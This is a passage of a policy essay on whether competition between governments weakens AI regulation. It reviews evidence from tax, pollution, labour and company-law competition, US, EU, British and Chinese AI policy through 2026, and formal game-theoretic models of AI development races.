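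Yet rich countries kept tightening their environmental rules. Katharina Holzinger, Christoph Knill and Thomas Sommerer compared 40 environmental policies in 24 countries between 1970 and 2000. The policies became much more alike, which they attributed mainly to international agreements and to governments learning from one another. They found no sign that competition for business had played a part. David Konisky studied how American states enforced federal pollution laws from 1985 to 2000 and found that states did respond to enforcement by the states they competed with, tightening their own enforcement as well as relaxing it to match.

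The size of the costs may explain much of the difference between taxes and pollution rules. A tax takes a share of a company's profit, and the company can sometimes avoid it by moving profits between subsidiaries. In the early 1990s, pollution control made up about 2 percent or less of total costs for most American industries, and avoiding it meant moving a factory. Voters also notice dirty air, so weak rules lose politicians support at home.

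Labour standards come closer to a race to the bottom in poorer countries. Ronald Davies and Krishna Vadlamannati studied 135 countries from 1985 to 2002 and found that when competing countries' standards fell, a country's own tended to fall too. The effect was stronger for the enforcement of labour laws than for the laws themselves, and it was strongest in countries where standards were already weak. A country can therefore compete by weakening enforcement, for example by sending fewer inspectors, without changing its laws.

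Layna Mosley and Saika Uno found that, among 90 developing countries between 1986 and 2002, those that received more foreign direct investment respected workers' collective rights more, while those that traded more respected them less. These correlations can't prove why, but a multinational that builds its own factory may bring better practices with it, whereas a local supplier competing for export orders is under more pressure to cut costs.

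### What happened to company law

Researchers have studied company charters for longer but agree less about them. Several studies reviewed by Kahan found that companies' share prices generally rose by about 1 percent when they announced a switch in their state of incorporation. Winter's side counts this as support. But shareholders have to approve a switch, so the studies may miss the cases Cary worried about, such as managers who keep a company in a state whose law protects them.

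Other tests have produced conflicting results. Two studies found that companies were more likely to stay in their home state if it had laws that protect managers against hostile takeovers, which fits Cary's view, while a third found that companies avoided states with strong laws of this kind. *The Irrelevance of Delaware Corporate Law* (Rhee, 2023) found no "Delaware premium" in the market values of Fortune 500 companies from 2015 to 2019. Magnuson criticises both camps for assuming that competition between states must lead to extremes.

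Competition between the states may also be weaker than either camp supposed. Kahan and Ehud Kamar argued in 2001 and 2002 that only Delaware was seriously trying to attract companies. Most other states would have earned little from doing so, and would have faced a political fight to set up a specialist court like Delaware's. Nevada later became a partial exception. It raised its maximum annual charge from $85 to $11,100 in 2003 and drew companies that wanted very lax rules. It attracts about 6 or 7 percent of the companies that register outside their home state. Romano notes that other federal countries have no equivalent of Delaware, so letting states write their own laws does not automatically lead to this kind of race.

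Delaware has recently behaved more like New York in the 1890s. After a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's Tesla pay package in January 2024, Tesla moved its registration to Texas, and other companies left or considered leaving. In March 2025 Delaware made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals with a company's controlling owner. Supporters said the change made the law clearer, but the threat of departures influenced its timing.

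Roe (2003), in *Delaware's Competition*, argues that Delaware's main competitor is the federal government, which takes over an issue, or threatens to, when the issue becomes important enough. This limits how far Delaware can go. Countries have no government above them to limit them in this way.

### Is the race a myth?

Daniel Drezner, a political scientist, called the race to the bottom a myth in a 2000 article in *Foreign Policy*. He found no evidence that freer trade and investment had generally lowered labour or environmental standards. He thought the idea survived because companies could use it to scare governments away from regulation, and opponents of globalisation could use it to argue against trade.

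The evidence on pollution mostly supports him. The evidence on tax counts against him, as do Davies and Vadlamannati's later results for countries with weak labour standards. But his explanation of why people keep making the race-to-the-bottom argument fits AI well, since a developer that dislikes a proposed law gains from warning about China whether or not the danger is real.

In a 1999 article, Gareth Porter suggested that industrialising countries might be "stuck at the bottom". Each government hesitates to raise its standards while its competitors keep theirs low. Standards therefore stay low without falling, and researchers who look only for cuts find no race. This can happen in both of the tables above, because neither state gains by moving alone from weak rules to strict ones.

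Porter's point is especially important for AI because most governments had no AI-specific rules in 2022, and so had little to repeal. Competition would show up mainly as failed bills, postponed duties, and laws that nobody proposes. Such cases are hard to count, and a government may also have good reasons to leave a new technology alone. Drezner can fairly reply that a theory is difficult to disprove if both falling and unchanging standards count as support for it. A better test is whether governments adopt stricter rules once they can do so together, as many did with the minimum tax.

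### Two accounts of AI regulation

Smuha (2021), in *From a 'Race to AI' to a 'Race to AI Regulation'*, was fairly optimistic about where competition would lead. Her argument, which is Vogel's mechanism applied to AI, is that a country that regulates first can gain an advantage. Its own companies learn to comply, and foreign companies that want to sell there must comply too. Those foreign companies then have higher costs than rivals that sell only at home, so they ask their own governments to adopt similar rules. When those governments eventually do, companies in their countries have to catch up with rules that the first country's companies already know.

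Smuha also doubted that AI meets the conditions for an ideal race to the top. Governments can write their own rules, but the effects of those rules are hard to compare, large states change course slowly, and moving people and data centres is expensive. Harm can also cross borders. She therefore favoured having states agree on a common minimum and experiment above it. She warned, however, that a minimum every state can accept might be very low, and that a mistake in a worldwide rule would affect every country.

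She was writing when governments had mostly published voluntary principles, and she guessed that other countries might follow the EU in passing binding laws, as South Korea has since done. She relied partly on the idea that customers prefer trustworthy AI and will pay for it, which is less convincing for catastrophic risks. Customers can notice when a chatbot makes things up, but they have little reason to pay more for one that refuses to help a stranger build a weapon.

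Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, are more pessimistic. They describe a game in three steps. A government regulates what happens inside its borders. Companies then comply, leave the market, or move the regulated activity abroad while still trying to serve the same customers. Finally, the government either tolerates this evasion or extends its rules to activities abroad. For instance, Google scanned books for its search service in the United States, where copyright law was more favourable. Europeans could use the service even though European law did not apply to the copying.

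A company that moves to another country can also share its gains from the move with that country's government. Ireland attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation and gained well-paid jobs, while other EU countries bore some of the downsides. Luxembourg and the Netherlands then matched some of Ireland's incentives. Competition between governments can have four kinds of outcome, depending mainly on how much the governments disagree and how much companies lose by making different products for different countries.

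| World | When it arises | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Many local systems | Adapting products is cheap, and governments tolerate some evasion | Consumer protection |
| International harmonisation | Differences become so costly that governments agree to reduce them | Cooperation on company mergers |
| One state's rules spread (the Brussels effect) | Companies want a single product, and other governments don't insist on different rules | Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C chargers on iPhones |
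| Fragmentation | Governments insist on their own rules whatever the cost | Google and Meta leaving China |

Lancieri and colleagues expect AI to end up mostly in the fourth world, with groups of friendly countries cooperating where it suits them. Governments care too much about leading in AI to accept foreign rules, and some may settle for worse models to keep control. A race to the bottom remains possible there if companies play governments off against one another. In a summary for the website ProMarket, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold described President Trump's January 2025 order on AI as a possible invitation for companies to move to the United States.

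Their framework helps show what governments and companies can do, but it doesn't include estimates of how likely each world is. They also expected access to data to replace chips as the main bottleneck, but in late 2026 a chip shortage was still holding back Chinese developers.

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) argued that parts of the EU's rules would probably spread, especially through large American companies selling high-risk systems. These companies could use one set of safety procedures everywhere for convenience, even as their government refuses to copy European law. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) considers another possibility, that the AI Act is one approach among several and governments learn from each other without any of them setting the global standard.

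### Which conditions hold for AI

AI companies can easily move some of their work. Chinese developers already train models in rented data centres abroad, and a company can run a training job in another country without moving its researchers. Moving a whole laboratory is much harder, because a laboratory needs skilled staff, electricity and large numbers of chips.

Moving also doesn't help a company escape rules that depend on where it sells, such as the EU's duties for general-purpose models. But a developer could avoid a cap on training compute by training in another country, unless the government also controlled what its companies did abroad. Lancieri and colleagues point to a gap of this kind in the AI Act's copyright duty, because it is unclear whether European copyright law covers training outside the EU.

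Whether a company would move to avoid a rule depends on how burdensome the rule is. If Scott Alexander is right that the California and New York laws would delay a frontier developer by only a few days, no sensible company would move to avoid them. A company might move, though, to avoid having to get a licence before every large training run. The companies that a burdensome rule would hurt most are likely to threaten to leave, and a government can't easily tell which of them mean it.

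AI most clearly meets the condition that harm falls on others, at least for catastrophic risks. Smuha reasoned that a country that fails to protect people from AI will mostly hurt its own citizens, and so has a reason to act. This is plausible for unfair hiring software, but much less so for a model that helps someone attack computers abroad, or for open weights that anyone in the world can download. The developer's home country gets much of the tax revenue and many of the jobs but suffers only part of the damage, so it will tend to demand less safety than the world as a whole would want.

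A race to the bottom is less likely because the United States, the EU and China all have markets that companies are reluctant to lose. But Meta and Apple have delayed or withheld products in Europe, and companies can often easily change an AI service for one country, for example by adding a label or blocking a topic only for users there. Safety testing is harder to limit to one country, since a developer that has tested a model for dangerous abilities to meet EU rules already has the results when it launches the same model in Texas. The Brussels effect is therefore more likely for tests of the model itself than for rules about what it may say.

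The theory therefore gives little reason to expect commercial competition to cause a race to the bottom over rules that are cheap to follow and apply wherever a company sells. Such competition is much more likely to weaken costly rules that apply only where a company develops its models.

### Competition for business and rivalry over security

Politicians who warn about China usually fear that Chinese developers will get ahead and that the Chinese government will use their models for military or political power. They don't usually mean that companies will move there, and American laboratories are not about to move to China to avoid SB 53.

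The two kinds of competition can involve different governments. If a laboratory moved from San Francisco to Austin to escape a California law, California would lose jobs and tax revenue, but China would gain nothing. The evidence from tax and pollution rules is relevant to this competition for business between California and Texas.

That evidence is a poor guide to rivalry over security. Here the 3 points in the payoff table stand for a strategic advantage, which a state can gain without any company relocating. A large market also gives little protection, because although the EU can keep an unsafe chatbot from its customers, it can't use market access to regulate a model that a foreign army never intends to sell. Governments publish their tax rates and pollution limits but may keep military AI secret, so each state would find it harder to tell whether its rival was keeping a promise.

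Advocates often combine the two. ITIF's *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (2026) says that the EU and other American allies burden leading Western companies with competition rules, while Chinese companies "operate under no comparable burden at home". It argues that this helps Chinese companies expand in those markets. That could be a commercial problem, although the EU's Digital Markets Act also covers China's ByteDance. But a rule about how Apple treats rival app stores has little to do with which country trains the most capable model. To show that such a rule endangers security, ITIF would need to show that it costs American developers enough revenue to slow their research.

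## Have governments weakened AI rules because of foreign competition?

Governments have weakened several AI rules since 2024, and some officials responsible said they were trying to stay ahead of other countries. A case is convincing evidence of a race to the bottom only if the government dropped, delayed or narrowed a rule, the decision-makers cited foreign competition as a reason, and no other cause, such as an election or domestic lobbying, explains the decision equally well.

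Pressure from a foreign government is different from foreign competition. Abiri notes that the Trump administration has pressed allies to loosen their AI rules. An ally that agrees in order to avoid tariffs is making a concession in a negotiation, and might have kept its rules if the only danger had been American companies getting ahead.

### Biden's order and California's SB 1047

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a replacement that makes it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", according to the text on the legal site CounselStack.

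The change of government explains the repeal of Biden's order at least as well as the competition Trump cited. The Republican platform of July 2024 had already promised the repeal, partly because the order supposedly imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI, and Trump revoked dozens of Biden's other orders on the same day. The New Republic's *Trump Quietly Killed AI Safeguard After Accepting Millions* suggests money as another explanation. It lists large gifts from AI executives and investors to Trump's political operation, and notes that his administration withdrew a related reporting rule in December 2025. Most of those gifts came after the platform, so they can't explain the promise to repeal, though they may have contributed to the later withdrawal.

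Foreign competition is a weaker explanation for the veto of California's SB 1047. The bill would have made developers of the most expensive models write and publish safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue developers whose models caused serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", and he did not cite competition from China. OpenAI had warned that the bill might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, but that concern was about losing business to anywhere else, including other American states. Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the requirement to publish safety plans but not the shutdown requirement.

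### Washington against the states

Supporters of federal preemption, which overrides state laws, have talked about China much more. Advertisements for a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that "we can't let China get the upper hand" (Homeland Security News Wire). The Senate removed the ban from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. Republicans tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but that attempt also failed.

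Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and barred states with "onerous" laws from some federal broadband money. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), one aim was to make sure American companies "can compete on the world stage".

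An executive order cannot cancel a state law, but federal opposition may have helped stop a bill in Utah that would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the state's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, later defeated a sitting state senator in the primary with nearly 70 percent of the vote. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he plans to reintroduce the bill in the next session.

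In May 2026 Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement for the state's 2024 AI act. The new law relies mainly on notices to the people affected, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, said it removes "many important safety and testing requirements". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the original act. But Polis had voiced doubts when he signed that act, and businesses in the state had lobbied against it ever since. Rules on how employers and lenders use AI also have little to do with whether China builds a better model.

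By contrast, Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026, although the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, had asked him to veto it. The association counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The association's main complaint is the cost of following many different rules. That is a reason to have one national law, which could be strict or lax.

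Congress has moved towards a stricter approach to AI. A House draft in June 2026 proposed overriding certain state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)), and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter opposing it. In July, two of the same House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would block only new state requirements for developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice.

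Later that month Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, proposed letting stricter state laws stand. She may go ahead without her Republican partner, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Her version would also require disclosures and audits from companies whose AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. As of early December, no federal statute overrides the states' laws on frontier models.

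### The order Trump cancelled and then signed

The best American evidence that foreign competition weakens AI rules comes from twelve days in the spring of 2026. On 21 May, Trump called off the signing of an order on AI and cybersecurity about three hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead".

The draft would have created a voluntary programme in which developers could give national security agencies access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, describe it as about the mildest step a government could take. They still accept that the wait had a drawback, citing a recent three-month period in which companies released six models.

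The president gave foreign competition as his reason. But Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, spoke to him in the hours before he cancelled. Sacks reportedly argued that voluntary review could turn into licensing and give China the lead. Another source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation". Lobbying explains the timing, but it included arguments about China, so its influence can't be neatly separated from that of foreign competition.

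The AI industry and the administration were also divided. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured the programme, according to Fortune (2026). Within the administration, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent worried that AI-led cyberattacks could damage the banking system, and Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI* reports that the cancellation caught him off guard.

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners". Those partners get the model before the public does, so the government could still see it more than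 30 days before a public launch. Like the draft, the order states that nothing in its part on these models authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

Industry had reportedly feared that a 90-day window would delay products or prevent companies from sharing models with allied countries' testers (The Washington Times, 2026). The shorter window is a real but small concession, because participation was voluntary and even 90 days would have reduced the American lead in released models only once, by three months at most.

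### Washington's sudden restrictions

Ten days after signing the order, the administration took a much harsher step. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using the company's new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. To comply, Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer.

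On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government approved. It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) quotes Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, calling the result "an almost complete moratorium on new releases". It also quotes a trade group that wanted a formal process instead of one-off decisions.

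The restrictions were brief. The department lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), and OpenAI's limits ended by 8 July. A White House official denied that OpenAI had ever needed permission (Axios, 2026, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*). The administration finished designing its voluntary testing programme in August.

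An administration committed to beating China had therefore taken its country's best models off the market for more than two weeks. Concern about foreign powers can tighten controls as well as loosen them, and in June 2026 it did both. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", while boasting of the government's "tremendous" regulatory power over AI companies (WYSO). His policy so far fits that description, with few fixed rules and sudden, sometimes severe intervention.

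### Europe's delays

European governments have worried more about American competitors than Chinese ones. In late 2023, during the last negotiations over the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for general-purpose models, partly to protect young companies such as France's Mistral. Emmanuel Macron warned that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced. The final Act kept the binding rules, with the strictest applying only to the most powerful models.

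Pressure grew again as the Act's later deadlines approached. Dozens of European companies asked for a two-year delay. A Commission spokesman said on 4 July 2025 that there would be no pause, but the Commission proposed one on 19 November. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July.

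| Rule | Original date | New date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as in hiring and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Enforcement of duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | No change |
| Ban on AI systems that make child abuse material or sexual content without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

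The Commission's main reasons for the delay were practical. In its proposal, available on the parliamentary document site IPEX, it said that member states were late in naming the authorities that would apply the Act, and that the technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready. Companies can't easily meet a duty before the standards that spell it out are finished, so the missing standards could explain the delay even if Europe had no competitors.

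The wait for standards explains the final law less well than it explains the Commission's first proposal, which linked the deadlines to the standards' arrival. The adopted text has fixed dates, so the duties will wait even if the standards are ready early. The delay is also part of a wider campaign to make Europe more competitive. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the EU diplomatic service's website, counts ten packages in that campaign since February 2025, on subjects that include agriculture and defence. Mondaq connects the package containing the delay to Mario Draghi's finding that technology accounts for much of the productivity gap between Europe and the United States.

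In the European Parliament, the Greens and the Left said that the EU had "yielded to blackmail", while several centrist and right-wing groups thought the changes did not go far enough (Agence Europe). Foreign competition was probably one of several causes of the changes, but it did not lead the EU to postpone the duties that deal with catastrophic risk.

The Commission also dropped a 2022 proposal for a directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation in court. It announced the withdrawal on 11 February 2025, the day J.D. Vance attacked excessive regulation in Paris, which made many people suspect American pressure. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said that the aim was competitiveness and that Washington had not forced the change. The Commission's official reason was that member states and Parliament were not going to agree. That is believable,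 because several governments had doubted the directive was needed once the EU updated its general law on defective products to cover software.

Britain is a better example of competition preventing a rule from being adopted. The Labour Party won the 2024 election promising binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In February 2025 The Guardian, citing unnamed sources, reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay in line with the Trump administration and partly for fear of making Britain less attractive to AI companies. A domestic dispute over whether developers may train on copyrighted work also held up legislation. Britain still had no such law by December 2026.

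### Governments that tightened their rules

China added AI rules after Trump repealed Biden's order, whereas a simple race to the bottom should have led other governments to loosen theirs. It introduced a labelling duty in September 2025 and rules on companion chatbots in July 2026. Sheehan adds that its regulators have broadened their concerns from censorship to users' mental health and job losses. China's clearest retreat came in 2023, when it softened its draft rules on generative AI while its companies were far behind ChatGPT, and it tightened regulation as they caught up.

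Washington's restrictions on access to frontier models gave India's government a reason to consider tightening its own rules, and it became more willing to legislate. S. Krishnan, India's top technology official, pointed to those restrictions in a July interview with NDTV Profit. He also said that India had exchanged notes on possible rules with the EU and with Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains, IANS reported.

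South Korea's general law took effect in January 2026, and Kazakhstan and Vietnam both passed general AI laws in late 2025.

American states also kept legislating, but they trimmed their bills. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and brought the text close to California's milder law, SB 53. AI companies had lobbied hard against the original version. Her office presented the result as a common standard for the two states.

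### How far the EU's rules have spread

In 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung expected the Brussels effect to reach AI, mainly through the high-risk systems of big American companies. They also expected some governments to copy the AI Act. They wrote before ChatGPT's release, when the draft Act had no separate duties for general-purpose models. The Act's duties for high-risk systems now don't apply until December 2027, so nobody can yet test the central part of the forecast.

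The prediction that other governments would follow the EU has been partly right. South Korea, Vietnam and Kazakhstan all put stricter duties on riskier uses of AI, as the EU does, and Brazil's Senate passed a similar bill in December 2024. But Canada's bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, and the minister who took over AI policy that spring said the country had focused too much on regulation. Japan chose a law without penalties, and India has said it will not copy the EU's law. The EU has also become a less attractive model since it delayed its own rules.

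OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the European code of practice for general-purpose models. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The safety frameworks that the code requires also benefit Americans. But many of these companies had promised in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such frameworks, before the European duties applied, and California's SB 53 now requires much the same of them. The EU gave legal force to a practice that was already spreading and probably made it more thorough.

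### Threats to leave

AI companies have threatened to leave more often than they have left. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act (remarks Abiri refers to). Within days he said the company had no plans to leave, and it has since opened offices in several European cities. OpenAI's warning about SB 1047 has not come true under the milder SB 53 either, since OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco.

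Some Chinese companies have used regulatory arbitrage to escape a rival country's controls rather than safety rules at home. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved to Singapore in 2025, apparently more because of American limits on investment and technology than because of any Chinese rule about AI. Moonshot trains models in rented data centres abroad because American export controls keep the best chips out of China.

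Few frontier developers, if any, appear to have moved their research to escape an AI safety law, probably mainly because the laws in force cost little to follow. Developers also have easier ways to resist than moving. Meta and Apple held products back from Europe, xAI sued Colorado, and a few phone calls stopped Trump's order in May.

### A race, a pause or convergence?

| Measure | What happened | Did officials cite foreign competition? | Main rival explanation |
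| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biden's order | Revoked | Yes | Change of government |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed; a milder law followed | Not as the stated reason | Objections to its design; lobbying |
| Federal preemption | No statute so far | Yes | Industry's dislike of differing state laws |
| US model testing | Window cut from 90 days to 30 | Yes | Lobbying; Trump's dislike of regulation |
| EU high-risk duties | Delayed by 12 to 16 months | Partly | Missing standards |
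| EU liability directive | Withdrawn | Partly | No agreement among lawmakers |
| British frontier AI bill | Postponed | Only according to unnamed sources | American pressure; copyright dispute |

Something other than foreign competition could plausibly explain each of these cases. Trump's cancelled order is the closest to a clear example, but it concerned a voluntary programme that he approved in a shorter form twelve days later. Foreign competition has mainly strengthened the case of people who already opposed a rule, as Daniel Drezner said of globalisation in 2000.

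The American cases also differ from regulatory competition in the strict sense, in which governments respond to one another's rules. Trump and Mike Johnson were reacting to how capable Chinese AI was or might become, at a time when China's rules were getting stricter. If American politicians loosen their laws because Chinese models are improving, stricter Chinese rules won't reassure them, and only a wider American lead or an agreement to slow down would.

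Europe has paused part of its law, but rules for frontier models seem to be converging on a fairly modest standard rather than weakening. California, New York and the EU all require, or will require from January, that the largest developers document how they handle catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. The FRONTIER Act would extend similar duties across the United States. Lawmakers have cut back proposals that went much further, and no government has adopted a licensing requirement for training.

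This record also leaves out laws that governments never proposed. Britain's missing bill is known only because a party had promised it in its manifesto.

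## What do formal models of an AI race predict?

Formal models predict that rivals racing to build powerful AI will take fewer precautions than would be best for them as a group, at least when the race is close, winning matters greatly and precautions slow development a lot. If one of those conditions changes, the same models can predict careful development. Most of these models are games like the two-state regulation game above, with a risk of disaster added.

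### Racing to the precipice

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team's ability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

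A team gets 1 point if it builds a working AI, 1 − *e* if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the team's enmity towards the others. With *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and with *e* = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. This is less strange than it sounds, because a company can know how many chips and researchers it has without knowing how hard the problem is. All *n* teams then face the same choice and settle on the same *s*, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. To find *s*, imagine that one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε:

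- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. A win is worth *s* to it and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so it gains ε*se*/μ.
- With probability 1/*n* it would have won anyway, and its AI is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster. This costs it ε/*n*.

In equilibrium no team can gain by changing its choice, so the gain equals the cost and *se*/μ = 1/*n*. This gives

*s* = μ/(*ne*),

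or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2 and five choose 1/5. The chance of disaster is therefore 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five.

Both teams in the two-team race would be better off if they could agree to take full precautions. Each would still win half the time, but its expected payoff would double from 1/4 to 1/2. If enmity were lower, at *e* = 1/2, both teams would take full precautions without an agreement.

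### Why knowing more can be worse

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams with *e* = 1:

| What the teams know | μ = 1 | μ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's ability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own ability | 67% | 33% |
| Everyone's ability | 67% | 42% |

If teams know only their own ability, weak teams take risks, and sometimes all the teams are weak. If everyone's ability is public, the danger comes from close races. A leader with *e* = 1 can keep its safety level only as high as its lead without being overtaken. If it is 0.1 ahead and keeps a safety level of 0.3, the second team can overtake it by lowering its own safety level to 0.1, so the leader lowers its level to 0.1. A leader that is a full point ahead takes full precautions.

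Disaster is least likely in this model when teams know no one's ability, including their own, because they can't tell how close the race is. Which of the other two cases is safer depends on enmity. If μ and *e* are both 1/2, the chance of disaster is 78 percent when teams know only their own ability and 67 percent when they know everyone's.

The result also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. When a small lead nearly guarantees victory, public knowledge of abilities remains more dangerous than private knowledge. In less decisive races, public knowledge is safer, because the benefit when states learn they are far apart in ability outweighs the harm when they learn they are close.

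Luck also makes states more careful in general. In the original model, the higher score always wins, and two states with no knowledge of abilities choose a safety level of 1/2 when μ and enmity are both 1. If a half-point lead wins only 92 percent of the time, they choose about 0.69, according to the formula in Emery-Xu and colleagues.

Knowing what a rival is doing is different from knowing how capable it is. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep developing a dangerous technology until they choose to stop for good. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because a firm that stops can count on its rival to follow. If they find out too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from the 2013 model that governments should keep their AI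 programmes secret. However, somewhat faster detection can also do harm when firms doubt each other's rationality, because it reduces what a firm loses by waiting for its rival to stop first.

### When regulating a race helps

In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han, Pereira and colleagues ask when regulation would improve on what developers do by themselves. They simulate a population of developers who tend to copy whoever is doing well. Pairs of developers race through many rounds towards a large prize, and earn a smaller income in each round. Safe developers pay for precautions. Unsafe developers skip them and work *v* times as fast, but with probability *p* a setback wipes out their earnings. A monitor may also catch unsafe developers in any round and take away that round's income.

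If the race is short, the prize matters far more than the income. Two unsafe developers reach it *v* times sooner and keep it with probability 1 − *p*, so they do better than two safe ones if *v*(1 − *p*) is more than 1. Safety is therefore better for the group when *p* is above 1 − 1/*v*. But an unsafe developer also beats a safe one to the prize, so corner-cutting keeps spreading until *p* reaches 1 − 1/(3*v*). For developers who gain 50 percent in speed by cutting corners (*v* = 1.5), there are three ranges:

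| Risk of a setback | Better for the developers | What spreads without regulation | Effect of requiring safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 33% | Speed | Speed | Slows useful work |
| 33% to 78% | Safety | Speed | Helps |
| Above 78% | Safety | Safety | Little |

The middle range grows when more developers take part, because it becomes more likely that at least one will cut corners and win.

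In a very long race, the prize is too distant to matter much, so developers compete for income. Safe behaviour usually spreads without intervention, and it can spread even when developers would earn more if they all skipped precautions. Suppose that each round brings in 4 points for a pair to share, precautions cost 1 point, the monitor catches half of all unsafe work and the risk of a setback is 10 percent. In the model, two safe developers then earn 1 point each per round, and two unsafe ones earn 1.35. But when a safe developer competes with an unsafe one, the safe one earns 1.8 points and the unsafe one earns 1.08, so safe behaviour spreads. In this case Han and colleagues would loosen the monitoring; without any, two unsafe developers would earn 1.8 points each. A follow-up, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), gave some developers more connections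 and influence than others, and the best behaviour for the group still depended on the length of the race.

This is a useful warning against assuming that every race needs the same rules, but the thresholds are far too high for catastrophic risks because they count only the developers' own gains and losses. If each setback also harmed outsiders ten times as much as it harmed the developer, the risk below which speed is better would fall from 33 percent to 3 percent. For a government worried about engineered pandemics, regulation would therefore help at much lower levels of risk than those in the table.

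### How a weak rule can backfire

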